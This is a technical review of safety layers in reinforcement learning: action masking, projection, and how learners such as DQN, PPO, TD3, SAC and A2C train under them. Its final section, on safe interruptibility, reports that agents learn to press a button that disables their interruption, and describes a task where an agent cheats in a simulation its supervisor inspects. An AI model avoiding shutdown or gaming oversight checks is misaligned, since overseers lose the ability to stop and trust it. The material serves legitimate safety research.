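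In theory, PPO and the other learners may not need information about the safety layer. The theorem by Oh and colleagues on optimal policies holds even for a policy trained without any information about the filter, which supports using the proposed-action tuple without a penalty. However, the theorem concerns the end point of training, and the flat stretch in TD3's Q-function shows how a learner can fail to reach it.

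### Masking inside the update

DQN, as explained earlier, has to apply the mask in its update as well as in its choice of action. The masked target is

*r* + *γ* × max *Q*(*s′*, *a*), with the maximum taken only over actions that are safe in *s′*,

where *r* is the reward and *γ* the discount. Leaving the mask out of this maximum does more than distort one estimate. It can send the agent down the wrong path many steps before the layer has anything to block.

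*Deep Constrained Q-learning* (2020) illustrates this with a small decision problem. The upper path from the start leads to a fork, where one branch gives a reward of 3 but passes through an unsafe state, and the other gives 1. The lower path is safe and gives 2. Ordinary Q-learning assigns the upper path a value of 3 and takes it. A safety check applied only when the agent acts then blocks the unsafe branch, so the agent gets 1. If the learning update also masks unsafe actions, the maximum at the fork covers only safe ones. The upper path then gets its true value of 1, and the agent chooses the lower path and gets 2.

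The ordinary learner in that example had tried the unsafe branch, but an agent that trains under a mask never does, so its values for blocked actions are never corrected. This causes particular trouble in tasks with a penalty for every step. With a reward of −1 per step and a discount of 0.99, a state 50 steps from the goal has a true value of about −39.5. If the learner keeps its values in a table that starts at zero, a blocked action in that state still has a value of 0, which is higher than the agent can achieve with any allowed action. The target for a step into that state is then −1 + 0.99 × 0 = −1, unless the mask is also applied when computing the target, which gives −1 + 0.99 × (−39.5), or about −40.1. The difference would be less clear with a neural network, because it generalises from the allowed actions to the blocked one.

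PPO needs the mask in its update because the probabilities left after masking form a policy of their own. *Dynamic Interval Restrictions on Action Spaces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the usual method, which adds a large negative number to the network's score for each blocked action so that its probability falls to zero. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020), Huang and Ontañón justify training with the mask theoretically and show in experiments that masking matters more as the number of invalid actions grows.

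The mask has to be the same when the agent acts and when PPO updates the policy. In the earlier example at the eastern edge, the mask raised the probability of north from 0.2 to 0.5. PPO divides each action's current probability by its probability when the agent acted. If a programmer forgets the mask in the update, the software divides 0.2 by 0.5 and gets 0.4, as though north had become much less likely, even though the policy has not changed. With the common clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, PPO then ignores every step north that went worse than expected, because the ratio is already below 0.8. The robot remains safe throughout, so counting violations would not reveal the bug.

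### Five learners on two control tasks

The broadest test of these choices is a benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, whose final version appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2023. They combined five learners (TD3, SAC, DQN, and continuous and discrete PPO) with replacement, projection and masking, and varied the learning tuple. The agents had to keep an inverted pendulum upright or fly a quadrotor in two dimensions.

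Every layer prevented every violation with every learner, as the proof behind the layers predicts. The reward results are more informative because no theorem predicts them. Replacement earned the best average reward, and adding a penalty whenever the layer intervened improved training. Recording the executed action made replacement perform worse, most visibly with PPO.

The PPO result is consistent with the calculation above. It also makes sense that replacement did worst, because projection moves an action only as far as the safety limit, while a replacement can land anywhere in the safe set. If the layer had replaced the proposed 0.8 with full reverse, −1, the factor in PPO's update would have been (−1 − 0.6) / 0.04 = −40 instead of −10. Off-policy learners can safely store such an action, but they learn little from it about actions near their own proposals.

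The main comparisons average over the five learners, and an average can rise while one learner gets worse. A team that uses only SAC therefore can't infer from the ranking that replacement is the best choice for SAC. Krasowski and colleagues give practical guidance that depends on the safety specification, the type of action and the learner.

It is unclear how far the ranking carries over to other tasks. Both systems have few dimensions, and the researchers had a model of each that they could use to verify actions. Both tasks also reward the agent for staying under control. A backup controller that returns the pendulum to upright earns reward by doing so, so replacing the agent's action with the backup's can improve performance as well as safety. On the table, a backup that always brakes would keep the robot away from its dock. Replacement may well rank lower in tasks where safety and progress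 conflict.

### One layer on several learners since 2023

*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) shows how an average can hide a reversal. It presents a shield as a "learner-agnostic wrapper" and tests it with DQN and Sarsa on a version of MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain the momentum to climb out. The car commits a violation if it leaves a set range of positions and speeds. Each setting had 30 seeds. A run counted as fully safe if it had no violations in 4,000 steps of training, and as successful if the car reached the goal at least once.

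| Runs out of 30 | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, fully safe | 9 | 30 |
| Sarsa, fully safe | 9 | 30 |
| DQN, reached the goal | 23 | 28 |
| Sarsa, reached the goal | 23 | 20 |

The shield worked equally well for both learners on safety, but it helped DQN with the task and hindered Sarsa. Pooling their results makes the shield appear to have almost no effect on the task, because the number of runs that reached the goal rose only from 46 to 48 out of 60.

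The paper attributes Sarsa's decline to the shield's caution, which restricts the car near the limits just when it needs momentum. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why DQN improved with the same kind of shield. DQN used a neural network with two hidden layers and began with fully random exploration, while Sarsa used a linear function and began with half as much exploration. Each learner's shield was also built from data collected during its own training, so the two shields may have differed.

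The learning tuple may also contribute to the gap between the two learners. DQN stored executed actions, which it can do safely, but the algorithm listing gives an ordinary DQN update that doesn't restrict the maximum to safe actions. Because the reward is −1 per step, blocked actions may have kept values that were too high and drawn the car toward the limits, where it could build momentum. Sarsa's target uses the agent's next action instead of the maximum, so it would avoid this overestimate. The experiment doesn't test this explanation. The gap could also be due to chance. In a rough calculation that treats all the runs as independent, a gap this wide would appear about 7 per cent of the time even if the shield affected both learners alike.

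When a safety measure doesn't alter the action a learner proposes, the proposed and executed actions are the same, which removes one possible source of differences between learners. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), for example, adds a reward term that encourages an agent to keep its distance from obstacles. After training with PPO, the researchers repeated the experiment with SAC and TD3, using 20 seeds each, to check whether the effect was specific to PPO. They then tested the agents with larger radii than those used in training.

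Both off-policy learners, TD3 and SAC, benefited from the extra term. At the largest radius, 85.5 per cent of TD3 runs reached the goal safely with the term and 5.1 per cent without it. Across the larger radii, the advantage ranged from 20.5 to 80.4 percentage points for TD3 and from 14.9 to 82.2 for SAC. Agents trained with the term passed obstacles at a distance of 54 millimetres (SAC) and 64 millimetres (TD3), compared with about 8 millimetres for agents trained without it. In the original setting, TD3 did worse with the term, succeeding in 88.7 per cent of runs compared with every run without it, although with 20 seeds that difference could be chance (p = 0.064). The results were much more uniform across learners than in MountainCar. However, a reward term does not provide a guarantee, and some agents trained with it still failed.

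*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) compares both types of learner under a correcting layer. It applies the same projection to TD3 and A2C, either as part of the environment, so the learner works with proposed actions, or as part of the policy, so it works with executed ones.

### Masking a continuous range

Masking removes the mismatch between proposed and executed actions, which makes it attractive for PPO. With continuous actions, masking maps the whole range of commands into the safe set. For example, a linear rescaling of [−1, 1] onto [−1, 0.2] turns a command of 0.8 into 0.08 and a command of 0 into −0.4. Every command then produces a safe action, and different commands still produce different actions.

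PPO can learn through such a mapping without bias. The rescaling squeezes the bell curve to 60 per cent of its width, which divides every probability density by 0.6. PPO compares the new policy's density with the old policy's, and both are divided by 0.6, so the factor cancels. However, the same command can now produce different speeds in different states. To stand still on this square, the robot has to command about 0.67, while in the middle of the table, where all speeds are safe, it has to command 0. The policy must learn how the mapping varies from state to state. Projection leaves safe commands unchanged, so the policy doesn't have to learn this.

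The continuous masking that Krasowski and colleagues proposed handles only intervals, meaning a separate lower and upper limit for each component of the action. When components interact, these limits can exclude safe actions. If a robot has two wheels with speeds between −1 and 1, and the sum of the speeds must not exceed 0.4, then speeds of 0.9 and −0.8 are safe together, but a mask that caps each wheel at 0.2 would rule them out. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) extends continuous masking to sets that are not intervals. Obstacles can also split the safe set, for example when a robot may pass a pillar on the left or right but not drive straight at it. *Dynamic Interval Restrictions* deals with limits that change in this way as a robot steers around obstacles.

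*Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* includes another method, the ray mask, among its safeguards. The mask picks a point well inside the safe set, called the safe centre, and shrinks each action toward it along a straight line. With a centre of −0.4, it compresses the range from −0.4 to 1 into the range from −0.4 to 0.2, so a command of 0.8 becomes about 0.11. Actions below −0.4 don't need to shrink, so full reverse stays at −1 and the robot can still back away quickly, as it can under plain rescaling.

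The researchers tried two ways of approximating the safe centre. One changed only unsafe actions. The other also adjusted safe actions, but smoothly, with no sudden change of behaviour at the limit. On the pendulum, where they could compute the centre exactly and the comparison was cleanest, the smooth version converged faster and to a better policy. On an energy-management task, the version that intervened less often converged faster at first but ended with a worse policy. They conclude that "smooth safeguards appear more critical than rare interventions for learning". This finding conflicts with the common design goal of correcting the agent as little as possible, and it is a reason not to judge a safety layer by its intervention rate alone.

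*CAMEL* (2025) adapts TD3 to a looser kind of mask. A large language model supplies a rule that suggests an action for each state, and the mask allows only actions within a band around that suggestion. TD3's policy outputs a number between 0 and 1, which the software maps onto the band. Because the suggestions may be poor, the mask applies only part of the time, and the agent also learns from unrestricted actions. This protects the agent from poor suggestions, but the mask can't guarantee safety. A robot trained this way would still need a separate layer to check its unrestricted actions.

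## Projection to the nearest safe action with stochastic and deterministic policies

Projection is a hard test of the claim that a safety layer works with any learner. In a given state, it corrects a given action the same way whichever learner proposed it, but its effect on the *gradient*, the direction and size of the change that training makes to the policy, differs between learners. Switching between two standard ways of connecting the projection doesn't change how A2C learns, but TD3 can learn well with one and fail with the other.

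### Many proposals, one movement

If *a* is the proposed action and *S* is the set of safe actions in the current state, projection outputs

Φ(*a*) = the action *x* in *S* that minimises ½‖*x* − *a*‖²,

where ‖*x* − *a*‖ is the straight-line distance between the two actions. A safe proposal is its own nearest safe action, so it passes through unchanged. The method usually assumes that *S* is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two safe actions contains only safe actions. Otherwise there can be a tie, as when a robot could swerve equally far to either side of a pillar.

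Suppose each action now sets two speeds for the robot on the table, one eastward and one northward, each between −1 and 1 metre per second. Near the eastern edge, the eastward speed must not exceed 0.2, but any northward speed is safe.

| Proposed (east, north) | Executed (east, north) |
|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.5) |
| (0.8, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.5) |
| (1.0, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.5) |
| (0.8, −0.4) | (0.2, −0.4) |

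The top three proposals lead to the same movement, which is the action aliasing described earlier. Hannah Markgraf and five colleagues named the effect in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, a 2025 preprint published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in March 2026. In general, projection sends all the unsafe actions on a line perpendicular to the boundary to the same boundary point. Aliasing is worse at corners, where a whole area of actions can project to one point. If the northward speed also had a limit of 0.2, every proposal in the square where both speeds exceed 0.2 would become (0.2, 0.2).

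Aliasing hides only part of the information. The learner can't tell an eastward command of 0.8 from one of 0.3, but it can still find out which northward speed works best.

### Two places to connect the projection

In the *layer-in-environment* version, the learner treats the projection as part of the environment, so the learning code needs no changes. The learner proposes (0.8, 0.5), observes what happens, and learns the value of proposing (0.8, 0.5).

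In the *layer-in-policy* version, the projection is the last step of the policy, so the policy now outputs (0.2, 0.5), and a Q-function learns the value of executed actions only. Improving the policy requires differentiating the solution of the minimisation problem to find how a small change in the proposal would change the projected action. Computing each target for the Q-function also requires projecting the next action.

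The robot behaves the same way in both versions. It proposes an action based on the state, takes the nearest safe action, then receives a reward and reaches a new state. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is also the same. Any policy in one version has a counterpart in the other that makes the robot move identically, because every safe action is its own projection. However, they acknowledge that learners with continuous states and actions rarely find an optimal policy, so this result has little bearing on practice, and the course of training matters more.

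### The flat critic and the missing gradient

Researchers call the value function that guides a policy's updates the *critic*. For TD3 it is the Q-function, whose slope the policy follows. Suppose the dock lies to the north-west, and the true value of executing eastward speed *e* and northward speed *n* on this square is

*Q*(*e*, *n*) = 4 − (*e* + 0.5)² − (*n* − 0.3)².

The best action is (−0.5, 0.3), which is safe and has a value of 4. TD3 currently outputs (0.8, 0.5), and the layer executes (0.2, 0.5), which has a value of 3.47.

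In the layer-in-environment version, the critic scores proposals. Every proposal with an eastward speed of 0.2 or more and a northward speed of 0.5 is worth 3.47, so an accurate critic is flat in the eastward direction, as it was when the robot had only one speed to choose. Its slope at (0.8, 0.5) is (0, −0.4). TD3 therefore lowers the northward speed toward 0.3 but leaves the eastward speed at 0.8. The robot ends up executing (0.2, 0.3), worth 3.51, and TD3 never learns that turning round would be better.

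The critic in the layer-in-policy version scores executed actions, and its slope at (0.2, 0.5) is (−1.4, −0.4), which correctly points west. But TD3 multiplies this slope by the sensitivity of the projection. That sensitivity is 0 for eastward speed, because a small change in the proposed speed doesn't change the executed one, and 1 for northward speed, because a change there carries over in full. The product is (0, −0.4), which has no westward part. At a corner where both limits apply, both sensitivities are 0 and the policy learns nothing from the step. This is known as the zero-gradient problem.

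With a perfect critic, both versions give the same update and get stuck in the same place. They differ in practice because learned critics are imperfect. The critic is a neural network that fits a smooth surface to limited data. In the layer-in-environment version, it may therefore keep some slope where the true function is flat, and that slope can lead the policy back to safe actions. In the layer-in-policy version, the software computes the zero slope exactly, however inaccurate the critic is. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expect aliasing to do more harm when the layer is in the policy. This prediction is reasonable but not proven, since an error in the critic could just as well create a slope that leads the policy further from safe actions.

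### Why A2C makes identical updates

A2C's critic estimates the value of states, not actions, so it provides no gradient with respect to actions to update the policy. Markgraf and colleagues prove in four steps that, for such a learner, the two connections produce the same updates throughout training.

1. Start both versions with the same network weights and random draws. They make the same proposal, and the projection turns it into the same movement, so the reward and next state match.
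2. Both versions compute the same advantage. For a single step it is *r* + *γv*(*s′*) − *v*(*s*), which contains no action. With a reward of 0.5, a discount of 0.9 and state values of 3 before the step and 4 after it, the advantage is 1.1. A2C usually combines several such terms from later steps, but the same reasoning applies to each.
3. Both versions multiply the advantage by a factor that comes from the probability of the *proposed* action. In the earlier bell-curve example, that factor was 5 for a proposal of 0.8, so the push on the mean here is proportional to 5.5.
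4. The policy and the critic therefore change by the same amount in both versions. The next update starts from matching weights again, and the argument repeats.

The third step needs justification, because a layer-in-policy learner would seem to need the probability of the executed action. But projection moves every proposal above the limit to exactly 0.2, so the executed actions no longer have an ordinary probability density. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) therefore replace the projection with a smooth approximation that never sends two nearby proposals to the same action. Converting probabilities through this approximation introduces an extra factor, but for a given proposal the factor doesn't depend on the policy's weights, so it drops out of the gradient. As the approximation approaches the true projection, the correct formula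 uses the proposal's probability together with the advantage of the executed action.

The argument fails for TD3 at the second step because TD3's critic takes an action as input. One version trains the critic on (0.8, 0.5) and the other on (0.2, 0.5), so the two critics differ after the first update. The third step also fails because TD3 uses the critic's slope where A2C uses a probability.

Aliasing still affects A2C, but it affects both versions equally. All eastward proposals above 0.2 have the same outcome, so A2C learns nothing by comparing them. It can learn that a slower speed would be better only from the 2.3 per cent of proposals that fall below the limit, and these become rarer if the bell curve narrows.

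### Results on four tasks

Markgraf and colleagues tested A2C and TD3 on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering a point robot past three obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. They repeated training seven times for each setting and tested each trained policy on ten random seeds. Their charts show interquartile means (averages of the middle half of the results) with 95 per cent bootstrap intervals, calculated by repeatedly resampling the results.

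For A2C, the two unmodified versions had the same average return in every task, as the proof requires. For TD3, the version with the safety layer in the policy did slightly better on the pendulum and clearly worse on the other three tasks, where several training runs failed to converge.

The researchers then tried three repairs. For the layer-in-environment version, they used the familiar reward penalty for corrections. For the layer-in-policy version, one repair adds the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions to the policy's training objective. In the example, this moves the eastward command from 0.8 toward the limit of 0.2, but the effect shrinks to zero there, so it can't move the command further toward −0.5. The other repair trains a second critic, the *penalty critic*, to predict the total future correction penalties for each proposed action. Because it accounts for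 later steps, it can steer the policy toward actions well inside the safe set.

The table lists TD3's mean returns from the paper's appendix. Returns closer to zero are better. For each repair, the table shows the return with the best of four penalty weights.

| Connection and repair (TD3) | Pendulum | Quadrotor | Navigation | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In environment | −11.5 | −49.4 | −34.2 | −16.1 |
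| In environment, reward penalty | −13.2 | −42.8 | −32.7 | −18.7 |
| In policy | −10.5 | −66.3 | −51.3 | −26.5 |
| In policy, distance term | −8.1 | −49.3 | −26.1 | −13.6 |
| In policy, penalty critic | −7.5 | −44.3 | −31.0 | −12.6 |

Both repairs made the layer-in-policy version work. The penalty critic did better on the two balancing tasks and the energy task, where safe behaviour and good performance mostly go together. The distance term did better in navigation, where an obstacle is always between the robot and its goal and the best safe action tends to lie on the boundary.

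In the paper's statistical tests, at least one repaired layer-in-policy version always matched or beat the layer-in-environment version with a penalty. This comparison gives the layer-in-policy side an advantage, because it had two repairs with four weights each, while the layer-in-environment side had one repair with four weights. The reward penalty also didn't reliably improve TD3, and every penalty weight lowered the mean return on the pendulum and in the energy task.

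Training TD3 also took between 3.6 and 12.5 times as long with the layer in the policy as with the layer in the environment. The gap was smallest in navigation, where the projection only has to check that an action lies in a known set. The other tasks require checking that every state the system might reach next is safe, which makes the projection slower to solve and differentiate. Markgraf and colleagues expect faster software to narrow the gap.

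A2C's results show that equal updates don't guarantee good learning. On the pendulum, both unmodified versions of A2C scored −177, while TD3 scored about −11 with the same layer. A reward penalty raised A2C's score to −24.6 at the best weight, and adding the distance term for the mean of its Gaussian policy raised it to −7.1. In navigation, A2C did better than TD3, scoring −19.5 against −34.2, and every repair made A2C worse. The tables have no results for either learner without a layer, so these gaps can't be attributed to projection alone.

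Some of the A2C data may be unreliable. In the energy task, A2C's figures for the distance term are identical to TD3's, probably because of a copying error. The reward penalty and the penalty critic should give the same results for A2C, but at a weight of 0.5 the appendix lists 7.3 corrections for one and 0.6 for the other. Neither problem affects the comparison of the unmodified versions.

### When the nearest action is the wrong one

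Gros and colleagues had already described the missing gradient for deterministic policies in 2020. Their formula multiplies the critic's slope by a matrix that, for straight boundaries, removes the part of the slope perpendicular to each active boundary. They recommend including this matrix because a learner that ignores the projection generally computes a biased gradient.

In the example with the dock to the north-west, leaving out the matrix gives a biased gradient of (−1.4, −0.4) instead of the correct (0, −0.4). The correct gradient can leave the policy stuck because it has no westward component. On this square, the extra westward push would help, since it would eventually bring the proposal back within the limit. But it can damage the policy in other states, because a single network chooses the robot's speed everywhere on the table. A push that makes no immediate difference at the edge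 can slow the robot in the middle, where the layer never intervenes.

Learners that simply pick the action with the highest Q-value have another problem. The safe action nearest to the best action overall need not be the best safe action. Suppose the dock now lies to the north-east and the robot would ideally move at (0.8, 0.5). If it has to slow to 0.2 eastward, it may do better to speed up northward. One Q-function with this property is

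*Q* = 4 − *x*² − *y*² − *xy*, where *x* = *e* − 0.8 and *y* = *n* − 0.5.

Projection gives (0.2, 0.5), which has a value of 3.64, but (0.2, 0.8) is also safe and has a value of 3.73. Gros and colleagues recommend searching for the safe action with the highest Q-value instead of projecting, and applying the same restriction in the learning target. This is the continuous counterpart of masking unsafe actions when taking the maximum in DQN.

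A newer proposal, *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters* (Lin and Xu, 2026), keeps the projection but weights distance in each direction by the curvature of the Q-function, so the layer avoids changes to the action that would lose the most value. In the example, this weighting would select (0.2, 0.8) exactly. Lin and Xu also derive a condition under which the weighted projection beats the ordinary one, and in simulated quadrotor flights their filter lost less value while keeping the vehicle safe. However, the layer loses some independence from the learner because it now needs a Q-function, which PPO and A2C don't normally train.

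### Evidence from a broader benchmark

On the four tasks used by Markgraf and colleagues, the layer-in-policy version of TD3 looks fragile. Results are more mixed in an earlier comparison by Kazumi Kasaura and colleagues, *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints*, which tested 13 variants of TD3 and SAC with ten seeds each. The results below are average rewards for TD3 on three simulated walking and running robots with limits on joint power.

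| Connection (TD3) | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| In environment | 5,826 | 3,193 | 3,409 |
| In environment, with penalty | 6,787 | 3,247 | 3,767 |
| In policy | 7,053 | 3,154 | 2,837 |
| In policy, with penalty | 7,306 | 3,290 | 3,292 |

The layer-in-policy version did better than the layer-in-environment version on HalfCheetah, about equally well on Hopper and worse on Walker2d, though the Walker2d gap is small relative to the variation between runs. Each network update in these runs used 16 stored steps instead of the usual 100, because differentiating the projection was too slow with 100. With 100 steps, the layer-in-environment version scored 8,255 on HalfCheetah, more than the layer-in-policy version scored with 16. An engineer with a fixed amount of computing time might therefore prefer the simpler layer-in-environment version even on HalfCheetah.

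The benchmark also includes a common shortcut, in which the critic trains on executed actions but the policy update ignores the projection. In a Walker2d task with two constraints, this version of TD3 scored 856, compared with 3,959 when both the policy and the critic used proposed actions. This is strong evidence against training the critic on one kind of action and the policy on the other.

Kasaura and colleagues point out that a safety layer can use a rule other than choosing the nearest safe action, since the learner can adapt to it. One alternative moves an unsafe proposal straight toward a point well inside the safe set and stops at the boundary. If that point is (−0.4, 0), the proposal (0.8, 0.5) becomes (0.2, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5) becomes about (0.2, 0.33). Projection would have sent both to (0.2, 0.5). Unsafe proposals in the same direction from the central point still become the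 same action. *Radial squashing*, which shrinks actions much as the ray mask does, removes that overlap, so no part of the gradient vanishes. These methods generally performed about as well as the differentiable projection and ran much faster. But SAC with radial squashing failed on one robot-arm task, scoring −2.3 while SAC with ordinary projection in the environment scored 18.2, and the researchers could not explain why.

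### PPO and SAC

The proof that both connections give identical updates covers only learners that follow directly from the basic policy-gradient formulas. Markgraf and colleagues exclude PPO and SAC because the modifications in these algorithms would need long derivations of their own.

PPO is the easier case. Like A2C, it has a state-value critic and uses the probability of a recorded action. If both versions record the proposed action, neither PPO's probability ratio nor its clipping rule involves the executed action. The four steps of the proof therefore appear to apply to PPO too, though Markgraf and colleagues don't prove this.

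SAC has a stochastic policy, like A2C, but updates it by following the slope of a Q-function, like TD3. It should therefore be vulnerable to both the flat critic and the missing gradient. SAC also rewards randomness, which it measures from the probability of its actions, but projected actions have no ordinary density at the boundary. For this reason, Kasaura and colleagues doubted that SAC could work with a differentiable projection.

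Cinun and Hu (2026), in *SAFTER*, made the combination work by measuring the randomness of the proposed actions, before projection. They trained SAC to steer a four-legged robot past obstacles and tested it in simulated layouts that differed from the training maps. In one comparison, they kept the layer's corrections the same but trained either with the projection's true sensitivity to changes in the proposed action or as if every change carried over in full to the corrected action. In the least familiar layout, the robot reached its goal in 61.4 per cent of attempts with the true sensitivity and 6.2 per cent without it.

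This result supports the recommendation from Gros and colleagues to include the correction. Its apparent conflict with TD3's failures may come from differences between the safety layers. Cinun and Hu combine thousands of safety conditions into one linear limit on a command with three components, so the exact gradient loses one direction out of three. The quadrotor in the study by Markgraf and colleagues has two action components and several possible limits, so the gradient can lose both directions. SAC's random proposals may also fall inside the safe set often enough to provide a useful gradient. The comparison has no version with the layer in the environment, so it can't establish which connection is better for SAC. The reported spread comes from repeated tests of fixed policies, so it is weak evidence of how much results would vary between training runs.

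*SAGE* (2026), a method for robots that work alongside people, instead avoids exact differentiation near active limits. During training it uses a softened projection that only partly corrects an unsafe action. With a softness setting of 4, for example, an eastward proposal of 0.8 would become 0.32 instead of 0.2, and one-fifth of any change in the proposal would carry over, so the policy still receives some signal to turn back. Rewards and next states come from the action the robot executes, while the policy's probabilities refer to the proposal, as in the formula from Gros and colleagues.

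Putting the layer in the environment doesn't protect SAC from aliasing either. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, trained SAC to control a cart with a pole balanced on it, using a filter that makes the smallest correction needed to satisfy a learned model's safety limits. Four of ten training runs never learned the task, with returns between 8 and 32, compared with about 136 for the rest. In a stalled run, the filter mapped 55 per cent of the action range to a single action, and the critic's estimates varied by less than 0.001 across the whole range, compared with 1.14 in a healthy run. This is an extreme case of the flat critic, which the network's imperfections did not prevent.

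Penalizing corrections with a weight of 0.3 fixed all four runs and did not affect the healthy ones. With a weight of 1, one run recovered only partially. Training the critic on executed actions did not solve the problem. Even with the penalty, one run in ten still stalled, and training took about six times as long because the filter had to correct every action used in a learning target.

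## Whether the learner adapts to being overridden

An agent that a safety layer keeps overriding in the same place may learn to avoid that place, or to seek it out if the layer's actions earn more reward than its own. It may also come to depend on the layer and never learn to stay safe without it, or it may learn as if the overrides had not happened. How the learner should respond depends on what the override is for. For example, an operator who occasionally stops a robot by hand does not want the robot to learn to dodge the stop button, while an engineer who fits a permanent speed limiter wants a policy that works well with the limiter on.

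### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or earn more reward by carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and then the operator has to shut the robot down and carry it in. These interruptions reduce the reward the robot earns outside, which gives it a reason to stay indoors, although nobody meant to change its task.

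"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour instead of an event in the world. During an interruption, a different policy chooses the actions, such as halting the robot or backing it away from a cliff. The scheme needs a rule for when to interrupt, a policy to take over, and a cap on the probability that an interruption takes effect. A learner is *safely interruptible* if, for every such rule and takeover policy, the cap can rise toward 1 while the learner's own policy still approaches the best policy for a world without interruptions. The agent should "act as if it would never be interrupted again", so it has no reason to avoid or seek interruptions.

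Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning meets this definition under certain conditions. The environment must have finitely many states, each reachable from every other, rewards must be bounded, and the size of the updates must shrink at a suitable rate. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often, even as its random exploration fades. This last condition explains the cap, because an operator who always interrupted the agent in one state would prevent it from trying other actions there.

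The cap is awkward for an emergency stop because it means some stop commands will fail. One schedule that satisfies the proof sets the cap to 1 − *c*/log *t* after *t* steps, where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. With *c* = 1, a stop command would still fail about 7 per cent of the time after a million steps. A smaller constant makes failures rarer but leaves the learner less room to explore. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the cap could rise faster.

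### One update with an override

Sarsa, the on-policy relative of Q-learning, does not meet the definition. A single update shows the difference. Suppose the discount is 0.9 and a step earns no reward but leads to a state where the best action is worth 10. Half the time, the operator forces an action worth 2 instead.

Q-learning looks up the best next action, whatever the agent actually does, so its target is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Sarsa uses the action that follows in practice. Its target is 9 half the time and 1.8 the other half, which averages

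0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2) = 5.4.

Now suppose another route is worth 7 and has no interruptions. Q-learning prefers the interrupted route, which it values at 9, while Sarsa prefers the route worth 7 and so steers the agent away from the operator. Sarsa's choice earns more, since the interrupted route earns only 5.4 on average. The operator still wants the agent to ignore interruptions when it learns, as Q-learning does, even though this earns less reward.

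Early in training, the agent's own choices in that state may still be poor, worth −4 on average. If the layer forces an action worth 2 half the time, the same averaging raises the state's value to −1, so Sarsa may favour places where the layer takes over.

Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa with a small change. Their version, *Safe-Sarsa*, draws the next action in the update from the agent's own policy, even when the operator forced a different one. In the example, its target becomes 9 as exploration fades. Orseau and Armstrong could not say whether policy-search methods, which include REINFORCE, can be repaired as easily.

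### The off switch and the whisky

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested the prediction with neural networks. They built nine small grid tasks covering eight safety problems. Their two main learners were A2C and Rainbow, an off-policy learner that adds several improvements to DQN.

In the off-switch task, the agent's direct path to the goal crosses a tile where it has a 50 per cent chance of being held until the episode ends. A button off the direct path disables the interruption. The agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching the goal, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the task, reports that the direct route takes 8 steps and returns 42, while the detour via the button takes 12 steps and returns 38. An interrupted episode returns about −100, so the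 direct route averages about −29, and an agent that maximises reward should press the button. The researchers' safety score, which the agent never sees, counts only uninterrupted episodes, so the direct route scores 4 points higher.

A2C learned to press the button, and Rainbow ignored the interruptions. Both results match the theory, and the Rainbow result goes beyond what Orseau and Armstrong proved. Their theorem covers learners that store values in a table and are interrupted with a probability that rises toward 1. Rainbow used a neural network, and its interruption probability stayed at 50 per cent.

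However, Leike and colleagues had to change their software to get this result. The interruption replaces the agent's move left with a move up, into a wall, and they made Rainbow learn from the executed move, up, instead of the proposed one. In the worked example, if the software records proposals, the best proposal in the next state is worth 10 half the time and 2 the other half, or 6 on average. Q-learning's target is then 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, the same as Sarsa's, so the learner has the same reason to avoid the operator.

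They also turned off multi-step returns, a usual feature of Rainbow that adds up the rewards from several executed steps before estimating the value of what follows. Those steps may include forced ones, so the feature makes Rainbow partly on-policy. With its usual settings, Rainbow may therefore not be as unaffected by overrides.

In the whisky task, a learner does worse if it ignores the change in its behaviour. The agent can collect 5 points by drinking whisky on its way to gold worth 50, but afterwards 90 per cent of its moves are random. Rainbow drank the whisky because its update values the next state as if the agent could still walk straight to the gold. When the researchers gave Rainbow a Sarsa update instead, it learned to avoid the whisky. This is better evidence about update rules than the off-switch result, which compared Rainbow with A2C, an algorithm that differs from it in many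 other ways.

A2C and Rainbow behaved differently on a task with no overrides, in which an opponent hid a reward in whichever of two boxes the agent seemed less likely to choose. A2C, whose policy is stochastic, learned to pick at random and did almost as well as possible. Rainbow learned to walk into a wall until a random exploratory move pushed it toward one of the boxes. This strategy worked until Rainbow had almost stopped exploring.

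Leike and colleagues trained each learner with 20 seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs, mainly because A2C was unstable. The curves therefore show only the best 15 runs for each learner, which makes the typical behaviour easier to see. But a designer also needs to know whether an occasional Rainbow run learns to press the button.

### Why off-policy learning does not settle the matter

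Whether a learner adapts to overrides depends on its objective, in particular on which next action its update refers to. These results suggest that off-policy learners ignore overrides and on-policy learners adapt to them, but Langlois and Everitt (2021) show in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that this rule is wrong. The repaired version of Sarsa, which they call Virtual Sarsa, is on-policy and still ignores overrides.

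They illustrate this with a task that the agent can do in a simulation or for real. The agent picks one, but 10 per cent of the time it ends up in the other. Cheating earns 1 instead of 0 in the simulation, and 3 instead of 2 in reality. Before a real task, a supervisor runs the agent's policy in the simulation. If the agent cheats there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets a reward of −3. The table shows what each learner did in all 100 training runs, with average rewards calculated from these rules.

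| Learner | Picks | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
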